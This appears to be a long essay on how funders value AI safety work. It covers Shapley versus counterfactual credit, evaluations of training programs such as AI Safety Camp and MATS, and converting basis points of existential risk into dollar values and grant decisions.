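Results can also overlap in the information they provide. For the fund choosing between agendas A and B, one test of A that was right 80% of the time was worth 0.35 bp. Two such tests with independent errors are worth 0.43 bp together, less than the 0.70 bp sum of their separate values.

- With probability 0.34, both results are good. A is worth 3.76 bp and the fund backs it.
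- With probability 0.32, the results disagree and cancel out. A is worth 2 bp, as it was before the tests, and the fund backs it.
- With probability 0.34, both results are bad. A is worth 0.24 bp, so the fund switches to B for 1.5 bp.

The average is 2.43 bp, compared with 2 bp without any test. The extra test adds only 0.08 bp because it changes the decision only when a bad result is followed by a good one. That happens 16% of the time, and the fund then switches back to A for a gain of 0.5 bp. The fund should therefore run the extra test only if the first result is bad. At $0.2 million a test, this halves the expected cost of the extra test, so it is worth running if a basis point is worth more than $1.25 million, rather than $2.5 million.

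Tests can also be worth more together than apart. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing by itself, but two bad results from such tests lower the chance that A works to 31%. That is below the 37.5% at which the fund switches, so the pair is worth 0.07 bp.

| In basis points | Each alone | Both | Counterfactual value of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and fix | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
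| Two interchangeable fixes | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Two results that halve a 10% risk | 500 | 750 | 250 | 375 |
| Two 80% tests | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.215 |
| Two 60% tests | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

These figures assume that the tests make independent errors. If both used the same flawed model and always failed together, the second test would add nothing.

### Training programs that share their alumni

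AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to count the people who would not have become safety researchers without it. The camp's organizers paid a consultancy $10,000 for the work. The consultancy's directors, including Yagudin, were alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently.

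The assessment followed 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If nobody who ignored the survey would have said the same, the share is 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

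Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000–300,000, a new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. People learning to do safety research on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund received an average of $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheap in comparison, but the eight cases show only that some careers changed after it. According to the assessment, the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have found another way into the field.

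Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that some researchers had attended the camp and then MATS, which made it hard to give each program its Shapley value. One such researcher, the forum user jacquesthibs, spent four months on a camp project, attended MATS twice and then lived on research grants. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, another participant said the camp had influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety, but MATS had more effect.

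Kidd proposed judging each program by how well it does its own stage of training, and giving the most money to whichever stage limits the flow of researchers. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organizers, rejected the idea of stages, arguing that people attend programs in different orders and that some return to the camp to help with a later project. Linsefors had asked the assessors to find out from people who had attended several programs what each had done for them.

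Several people and programs can claim credit for the same organization. The camp's organizers list two founders and four employees of Apollo Research, a safety organization, among their alumni. Apollo's chief executive and founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says it definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), quotes him as also crediting personal grants, his mentor at MATS and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. He may be right about all of them. But if MATS, the grants, the mentor, the donors and Hobbhahn himself were each necessary, then each has a counterfactual value of one whole Apollo.

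Coefficient Giving also reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working, or likely to work, on catastrophic risks. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program that Coefficient Giving was funding. If a respondent named four programs, all four could be credited with the same career. Coefficient Giving also warns that respondents may have thought of its programs because they knew who was asking.

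Several contributors can share credit for a single paper in the same way. Suppose a program trains a researcher, an employer gives the researcher a post and a funder pays for it. If the paper needs all three, each has a counterfactual value of one paper and a Shapley value of a third. If another program would have trained the researcher just as well, the first program's counterfactual value falls to zero, while the employer's and the funder's stay at one paper each. The Shapley values are then 5/12 each for the employer and the funder and 1/12 for each program, including the one that didn't train the researcher.

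### The audit of 17 programs

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined what 17 training programs had published about their effects. None had published data on a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Two had given the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one had given its full cost per outcome. Donors had put at least $70 million into such programs. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it.

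The auditor argued that a graduate who gets a job adds a researcher to the field only if the graduate would not have entered the field otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Programs ask their alumni about their own careers, but none had published anything on who else might have filled the job. The auditor cited *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring, which found that senior people were scarce and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research programs that year. If that estimate is roughly right, many junior jobs would have had another good candidate.

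What alumni value about a program doesn't establish how much credit it deserves for their later research. In an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited the program with better research skills, 30 with a stronger résumé and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills can produce more research, but a résumé or a reference may only decide which of two candidates gets the job. The analysis treats the survey results as an upper bound on what MATS might have achieved, because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

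#### How the programs replied

Kidd answered that MATS mainly tries to bring talented people into AI safety sooner, including people who would have arrived anyway. He cited the program's own survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 24% said MATS had brought it forward by at least a month. The auditor had already noted that the survey combines "possibly" with "probably", and that only 46% of alumni had replied. Speed has value, but starting someone six months early adds only half a year of research, much less than the whole career gained by bringing in someone who would otherwise never have entered the field.

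According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. He would welcome a capable independent evaluator, but thought one would need AI safety expertise that is hard to hire. He also opposed a suggestion to assign places at random, because mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor replied that comparing past applicants would not require changing anyone's place.

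ML4Good, another program, responded by publishing an assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder, and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Someone who works with ML4Good doubted that the people just above and just below the admission bar were the right ones to compare, since the program exists mostly for its three best participants. The auditor thought those three were also the most likely to succeed without it. Both points are reasonable, and they concern different decisions. A funder can learn from comparing people near the bar what a few more places would achieve, but not whether the program should exist.

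NunoSempere had suggested the same comparison for fellowships. It would be much better than asking alumni, but it can mislead if the two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose 60 fellows and 60 people who narrowly missed a place apply for 84 jobs. Without the program, each group would get 42. With it, the fellows get 48 and the others 36. Then 80% of fellows and 60% of the others have jobs, although the program has added nobody to the field. An evaluator who credited the program with the extra years of research that fellows do would count that gap as new research, although the fellows only displaced other people.

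The groups are also so small that the 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 16 points either way, which is why the auditor wants programs to pool their data. The auditor suggests asking employers whom they would otherwise have hired.

### The case for Shapley values

Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019), published years before his price thresholds, argues for dividing credit by Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets four conditions of fairness. The credits should add up to the total. People who make the same contribution should get the same credit. People who never add anything should get none. The credit for two pieces of work together should equal the sum of their separate credits. The condition about people who add nothing is independent of the other three, although Sempere suggests it might follow from them, because splitting the total equally among everyone, including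 those who add nothing, satisfies the other three.

In an example that Sempere takes from the forum user rohinmshah, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both donations and does 15 units of good, or each can fund a smaller project that needs one donation and does 10 units. Each donor has a counterfactual value of 15 if they fund the joint project and 10 if they fund the smaller ones, even though the smaller projects do more good in total (20 units). Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a smaller one, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better outcome.

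The example is a weaker objection to counterfactual reasoning than it looks. Alice's donation to the joint project does 15 units of good if Bob also gives and none if he doesn't, so she should choose it only if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to give. If Bob has already paid, she is right to join him, because otherwise his $1,000 achieves nothing. The problem comes from their deciding separately. If they choose together, they compare 15 units from the joint project with 20 from the smaller projects, and fund the smaller ones.

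Shapley values assign blame better than counterfactual values do. If ten people release a dangerous AI model and any one release would have done all the damage, the harm would have happened even if any one of them had held back. Counterfactual values therefore assign no blame to any of them, while Shapley values assign each a tenth of the harm. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further than Sempere and describes the Shapley value as indisputably the correct way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

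### The case against

A Shapley value requires an estimate of what every combination of contributors would have achieved. Ten contributors form 1,024 combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. A computer can sample the combinations instead of going through them all, but somebody still has to estimate what would have happened in each one sampled. For existential risk, NunoSempere now describes Shapley values as "even more impossible" than randomized trials. As a rough substitute, he suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a result needed. This works for the test and the fix, giving each half of 6 bp, or 3 bp, but it fails for the two interchangeable fixes because the estimate for each is already zero.

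Each contributor's share of the credit also depends on who counts as one contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though its work and results are the same. A training program's credit would also shrink if an evaluator listed an employer's managers, mentors and engineers separately.

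Contributors who do nothing can get credit too. Sempere considers a job worth 100 units of good, with several qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the employer gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two who never get the job. With seven, the employer should get 87.5 and each applicant 1.8, but Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six applicants. This division of credit makes some sense as a measure of how replaceable people are, but it is an odd way to record who did the work.

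### Past credit and the next dollar

The strongest objection to judging each grant on the assumption that the other will go ahead is that a fund can spend more than the results are worth. At NunoSempere's median price of $26.7 million per basis point, the test and the fix are together worth about $160 million. Suppose each would cost $100 million. The fund would approve both and pay $200 million for $160 million of benefit. If it used Shapley values instead, each grant would be worth 3 bp, or about $80 million, and the fund would correctly reject both.

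But if the fix already exists, spending $100 million on the test buys the whole 6 bp, so the fund should pay for it, even though the test's Shapley value is still only $80 million. To get both decisions right, the fund has to consider what its own choice would change. While neither project exists, it should judge the two together. Once one exists, it should consider only what the other would add.

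Sempere offers an informal proof that if everyone maximizes Shapley value per dollar, the group gets the most good for its money. This can fail when one donor's choice is already settled. Suppose a fund can afford one of two equally expensive projects. The first would remove 3 bp, but another donor will almost certainly pay for it, and the project has no use for more money. The second would remove 1 bp and has no other donor. Sharing credit for the first project gives the fund 1.5 bp, so that project looks like the better grant. But the total removed would be 4 bp if the fund chose the second project, and only 3 bp if it chose the first.

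Shapley values suit questions about the past in which people have to share something fixed. A donor who rewarded joint results after the fact and paid by counterfactual value would pay twice what the test and the fix achieved together, and nothing for two interchangeable fixes. A fund can learn what all its grants have achieved without either measure, by comparing the world with all of them to the world with none, which gives 6 bp in both cases.

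Whichever measure a fund uses, it should apply that measure to every option. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes four contributors who each spend $5,000. Each can claim the life at a counterfactual cost of $5,000, but the Shapley cost is $20,000. A donor who used Shapley values for alignment research and counterfactual values for malaria nets would make the nets look better just because the accounting differed.

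For training programs, Kidd's advice to fund the bottleneck suits decisions about new money. Suppose a camp prepares 100 people a year for a fellowship that has 60 places, and nobody becomes a researcher without both. Each program has a Shapley value of 30 researchers a year, but preparing one more person at the camp adds no researchers, while one more fellowship place adds one. If the fellowship grew to 120 places, the camp would become the bottleneck, and the next dollar should go there.

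## One project converted through every scale

Suppose a fund has $1 million to spend on technical alignment research. NunoSempere's median estimate is that the field has so far removed 0.0374 basis points (bp) of existential risk per $1 million spent. That is 3.7 microdooms, or about 30,000 expected lives saved among people alive today. Multiplying 0.0374 by a price per basis point gives the project's value in dollars.

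Most of the prices come from earlier estimates, but one comes from global health. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a common scale for the funder's grants in global health and wellbeing. Its unit, the "Open Phil dollar", is the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 of these units, and a grant should produce slightly more than 2,000 of them per dollar spent. A grant that just meets this bar buys a year of healthy life for about $50. If people alive today have 40 healthy years left on average, a basis point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 32 million healthy years, which the funder could buy through such grants for $1.6 billion.

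| Source of the price | Price of 1 bp | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's minimum | $5.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Zhang's going rate | $100 million to $1 billion | $3.7–37 million |
| Open Philanthropy's bar for health grants | $1.6 billion | $60 million |
| NunoSempere's maximum | $3.2 billion | $118 million |
| Present lives at $5,000 each | $3.5 billion | $131 million |
| Cotra's cost of saving the world | $20 billion | $748 million |
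| Hazem's 90 billion people at $4,000 each | $36 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Present and future people, discounted at 5% a year | $70 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 340 million Americans at $10 million each | $340 billion | $12.7 billion |

The project is worth more than its cost if a basis point is worth more than $26.7 million, which is true at every price considered here except $5.4 million. NunoSempere meant $5.4 million as an ambitious target, so failing at that price is not a reason to reject the project. It would miss the target even at his mean estimate of 0.136 bp per $1 million, which would make it worth $0.7 million at that price.

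The highest value in the table is 63,000 times the lowest, although the project removes the same amount of risk in every row. Most of the spread comes from using prices meant for different decisions. Open Philanthropy's figures alone can produce a 2,000-fold gap. The project is worth $120 billion if a year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, but only $60 million if it is valued at $50, which is what the funder would pay to gain that year elsewhere. A funder choosing between health and alignment should use the $60 million figure.

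### What $1 million of research buys

The amount of risk removed is about as uncertain as the price. Other estimates give the risk removed per career or per year of work, so to compare them, the next table assumes that each researcher costs $100,000 per year.

| Estimate | Date | Published figure | Risk removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of Paul Christiano's work | 2022 | 3 bp a year | 30 bp |
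| Model with logarithmic returns | 2023 | 49 microdooms a career | 0.98 bp |
| NunoSempere's field average | Published 2026, from older work | 0.0374 bp per $1 million | 0.0374 bp |
| Hazem's calculator with a 25% risk | 2026 | 0.63 microdooms a career | 0.017 bp |
| Hazem's calculator with its 0.75% risk | 2026 | 0.019 microdooms a career | 0.0005 bp |

The figure for Christiano is one participant's guess in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. At 3 bp a year, ten years of Christiano's work would reduce the risk by about 30 bp, roughly as much as NunoSempere's median implies for the whole field. Both estimates could be right if a few people do most of the useful work, but no fund can get ten years of work from such people for $1 million. The participant may also have meant 0.03% of the existing risk instead of 0.03 percentage points.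 If that risk is 10%, the reduction would be 0.3 bp a year.

The 49 microdooms come from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, which assumed a field of 350 people. The table treats a career as five years. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, the post that introduced Hazem's calculator, cites a count of about 1,100 people in the field in September 2025. At that size, the same model gives 16 microdooms per new career and 0.31 bp per $1 million.

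Hazem's figures assume a career of 3.6 years and count only 30% of its effect, a discount that NunoSempere's average does not include. Without that discount, and with the risk corrected to 25%, $1 million removes 0.058 bp of risk. This is fairly close to NunoSempere's 0.0374 bp, but it isn't strong confirmation, since both estimates depend on a guess about how much good a large amount of research does.

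The starting figure is also an average of past work, and the next $1 million will probably do less. If the next dollar does a sixth as much as the average one, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns, $1 million removes 0.006 bp. That reduction would be worth $0.6 million at the lower end of Zhang's range and $6 million at the upper end, so whether to fund the project would depend on the price used for a basis point.

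NunoSempere expects a smaller drop, or none, for money that goes to MATS, because the program selects talented people and gives them strong mentors. He thinks MATS is probably at least as cost-effective as the field's average. He prefers to start from the whole field because one researcher's effect is too small to picture. But dividing a guess about the field by its size doesn't reveal much about the particular researchers the fund is paying for.

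### Which choices change the decision

Many of the disputed numbers make no difference to a fund choosing between two alignment projects. Suppose $1 million would remove 0.05 basis points of risk if spent on interpretability, or 0.03 if spent on a new test for deception. At $5.4 million per basis point, the projects are worth $270,000 and $162,000. At $340 billion, they are worth $17 billion and $10.2 billion. Interpretability is five-thirds as valuable as the deception test in both cases, because both projects are multiplied by the same price. The value of a life and the number of future people cancel too, provided the projects reduce the same risk over the same period. A fund that has already set aside $1 million for alignment can choose between these projects without deciding whether Zhang or Cotra is right.

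An assumption can change how projects rank only if it affects them differently. Discounting does this when the work happens at different times. Suppose $1 million buys either ten years of research now or a training program whose graduates do 16 years of equally good research five years from now. If the fund counts years of research, the training program is worth more at any discount rate below 9.9%. Its 16 years are worth 12.5 years of research today at a rate of 5%, and 8 at 15%. Someone who agrees with Hazem that research stops mattering once AGI arrives, and who expects AGI within four years, should give the training program no credit.

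A ranking can also depend on how much weight the fund gives to each topic. If the same money buys ten years of work on current models or six years of theory, theory ranks higher when a year of work on current models counts for less than 0.6 of a year of theory. One commenter on Hazem's post argued that aligning today's models helps little with superintelligent ones and may crowd out work that would help more, so they would probably give work on current models a low weight. A researcher who expects today's methods to carry over would give it a high weight, but neither has a measurement to show which weight is right.

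Differences in the chance of harm matter at least as much. Suppose the interpretability project has a 70% chance of removing 0.05 bp and a 30% chance of adding 0.05 bp, while the test has a 95% chance of removing 0.03 bp and a 5% chance of adding 0.03 bp. The expected reduction is 0.02 bp for the interpretability project and 0.027 bp for the test, so the test now ranks first.

In reply to a reader, Hazem suggested giving safety research a 90% chance of cutting risk by 10% per doubling of staff and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. Applied equally to every project, this would reduce each one's value by about a fifth and leave their order unchanged. If the chance of harm were above 50% for all of them, every value would be negative and the fund should keep its money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, commented that getting a positive sign is the whole difficulty.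 In his view, even worthless research does harm because it distracts people. If he is right, a fund should spend much more time on whether a project helps or harms than on how large its effect is.

Other assumptions matter mainly for the choice between alignment research and something else. At $5,000 a life, $1 million spent on malaria nets saves 200 people. Counting only people alive today and not future generations, research would save as many if the same money removed 0.00025 bp of risk. NunoSempere's median is 150 times that threshold, and Hazem's default is about twice it. The bottom of NunoSempere's range for the whole field, 1 bp in total, works out to about five times the threshold.

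Thorstad objects to estimates that count a vast future, such as Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's figure of 14 cents per life for early asteroid detection. That objection has less force here, because at NunoSempere's median, alignment research saves present lives for about $33 each and would still look better than nets if nobody counted the future. A skeptic would do better to question the 0.0374 bp estimate, because if the field has achieved nothing or has done harm, no price per basis point will make the project worthwhile.

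### Numbers, rubrics and judgment

Some grantmakers would rather not estimate basis points. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had suggested judging projects by the microdooms they avert per dollar, but by 2025 thought these were very hard to estimate correctly and that funders mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgment. The manager believed most grantmakers shared this view.

A reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* similarly concluded that grant evaluators should use their intuitions about which research is valuable, because estimates like this one can produce enormous numbers. With 10^36 future people in the galaxy, each second of a typical researcher's career seemed to be worth about 10^22 lives. The reader thought the true value was much lower, because most papers have little influence, others would have made many of the same discoveries later, and the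 effects of research fade. But the 10^36 cancels when a fund compares two projects that reduce the same risk. The reader's other points are all reasons to enter lower numbers in the calculation, and a fund that relies on intuition instead may forget one of them.

Another reader raised a harder problem, citing Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who argued in 2011 that donors should not take even unbiased estimates of expected value literally. A very high estimate is more likely to be a mistake than a moderate one, and the less reliable the method, the further a donor should adjust the estimate towards the typical value. Suppose the cost-effectiveness of alignment projects usually varies by a factor of three around a typical value.

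- Project X looks ten times as good as a typical project, but the estimate is usually off by a factor of ten. After adjustment, X is 1.5 times as good as a typical project.
- Project Y looks four times as good, and the estimate is usually off by a factor of two. After adjustment, Y is 2.7 times as good.

A funder who compared only the headline estimates would choose X, but the adjustment puts Y ahead. The adjustment assumes that the logarithms of the values and the errors are normally distributed.

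NunoSempere also has doubts about direct estimates of risk, which he classes as a "maybe". Besides his price thresholds, he recommends counting intermediate results, such as research papers adjusted for quality. Counting papers is easier, but a fund comparing ten papers with a new law still has to put them on one scale. He is less favorable to rubrics, which award points for meeting listed criteria. Rubrics have the same problem of scale as ratings, and if a rubric gives too little weight to what matters most, a worse project may even get more points.

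He also advises against simply copying another fund's decisions. When two funds like the same project, each has a reason to wait for the other to pay for it, because it could then spend its own money on something else. If each mistakes the other's waiting for doubt about the project, neither may fund it, even if it is good.

One defender of rubrics directed an American AI policy group that closed in 2025 after several funders turned it down. He had previously helped run grants for homelessness programs, which could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments they had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. He thinks writing down the points makes evaluators decide what matters and lets applicants dispute the weights. Evaluators could still overrule the total if they explained why. One grantmaker objected that policy groups would try to earn points by, for example,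 holding useless meetings with congressional staff. The director replied that a good rubric could also score the quality of the meetings.

The director's homelessness example works because an evaluator can count apartments and most people agree that they help. An alignment rubric would have to award points for things like citations, and he doubts that citations have much to do with preventing a catastrophe. The weights also imply rates of exchange, such as 8 points of housing for 3 of insurance at full marks. A rubric for research would therefore need many of the judgments that go into a common scale, though it could help a fund apply them consistently.

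The director also argued that grantmakers who cannot estimate even the order of magnitude of a project's effect do not know enough to choose between individual grants. This is partly right. Rough estimates are good for finding very large differences between projects but poor at ranking similar ones. Suppose the errors in two estimates are independent and each is typically a factor of ten. If one project is really 100 times as good as the other, the estimates will put them in the right order 92% of the time. If it is only three times as good, they will do so 63% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

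Numerical estimates also let other people find mistakes. Michael Dickens, who commented on several of these estimates, published a rough comparison of conventional animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animals. A reader replied the same day that the test had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. If Dickens had said only that the test seemed promising, nobody could have made that correction.

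### The search for a GiveWell for AI safety

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. His example of what a donor might want to know was that $10 million for some organization would cut extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. If those are percentage points, the example is optimistic, at 0.1 to 1 bp per $1 million, or about 3 to 27 times NunoSempere's median. Trazzi knew of an annual review of alignment charities, but it had given no concrete measures of impact and had stopped in 2021.

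Dickens replied that no such evaluator existed. He said that nobody could match GiveWell's rigor, and that a rough estimate would rest on invented inputs that readers would dispute and that could completely change the result. He still thought people should make more of these estimates. He first wrote that nobody had made any, then corrected himself when another reader pointed to NunoSempere's work from 2021.

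Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, added that fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results than in global health. Comparing the two causes also raises questions in population ethics, such as how much future people count. These are good reasons to doubt a single ranking of all charities, but they matter less for a list limited to alignment projects, because many of the philosophical questions affect all the projects in much the same way.

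#### What funders keep to themselves

Some funders do make estimates. In the same discussion, an adviser at Longview Philanthropy, which helps donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Coefficient Giving also made estimates in its unpublished investigations of MATS. But the policy group's director says none of the funders he dealt with told him how many microdooms they expected his group to avert, or how many they would want for their money.

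Practice varies even within one fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that its managers make explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. A colleague had made them for whole classes of grants, such as independent researchers and websites, and then used rules of thumb for individual applications. Another manager compares each application with an imaginary grant that is only just worth making. If the application costs three times as much, the manager asks whether three of the imaginary grants would do more good. This method also uses a common scale, with the imaginary grant as its unit, but outsiders cannot check it because only the manager knows what that grant is.

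A staff member at Manifund, a funding platform, explained why so little is public. AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, few people are good at this kind of analysis, and those who publish it must be willing to criticize people they know. Open Philanthropy and Longview will have money whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to criticism. Manifund planned to release some rudimentary results. By April 2026 it had published one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and was not preparing any others.

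Open Philanthropy reduced some of these drawbacks for its health grants by publishing four simplified calculations with the grantees' names changed. In one, a trial would test whether atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, saves the lives of people with tuberculosis. Open Philanthropy expected 3.3 million patients to take the drug if it worked, and 0.6% of them to survive because of it. That is about 19,900 lives, or 539,500 years of healthy life, worth 54 billion Open Phil dollars. The grant would bring this benefit forward by one year. With a 40% chance of success and a total cost of $7 million, the return was about 3,000 Open Phil dollars per dollar spent, above the bar of 2,000.

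More than a year later, Open Philanthropy revised its inputs. It lowered the chance of success to 30%, raised the speedup from one year to three, and assumed that widespread use would take 18 years instead of 8. It says the return would be higher overall. If cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the original calculation assumed, the new return is about 5,700.

Another published example, a grant to develop a cheaper way of testing paint for lead, has an estimated return of about 6,500. Open Philanthropy notes that the grant would still meet the bar if any one input took its most pessimistic value. But because the inputs are public, readers can also check what happens when two of them change together. If half as many countries adopted the method and its developers deserved half as much of the credit, both within the stated ranges, the return would be about 1,600, which is below the bar.

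These calculations contain guesses much like those for alignment, including the chance of success, the speedup and the share of credit. But doctors can count tuberculosis cases and deaths, and a later trial can measure whether the drug works. No such check is possible for extinction risk. Open Philanthropy also weighs leadership, track record and benefits that are hard to model, and does not let the calculation alone decide a health grant. A fund has even more reason to look beyond the calculation for alignment grants. Changing the grantees' names would also protect them less in alignment, where most people know each other.

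Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, suggested a more modest kind of publication. An evaluator would state a set of assumptions about AI and estimate what another $1 million would achieve if they were true, then do the same for other common worldviews. A donor could use the estimates that matched their own beliefs and choose their own price per basis point.
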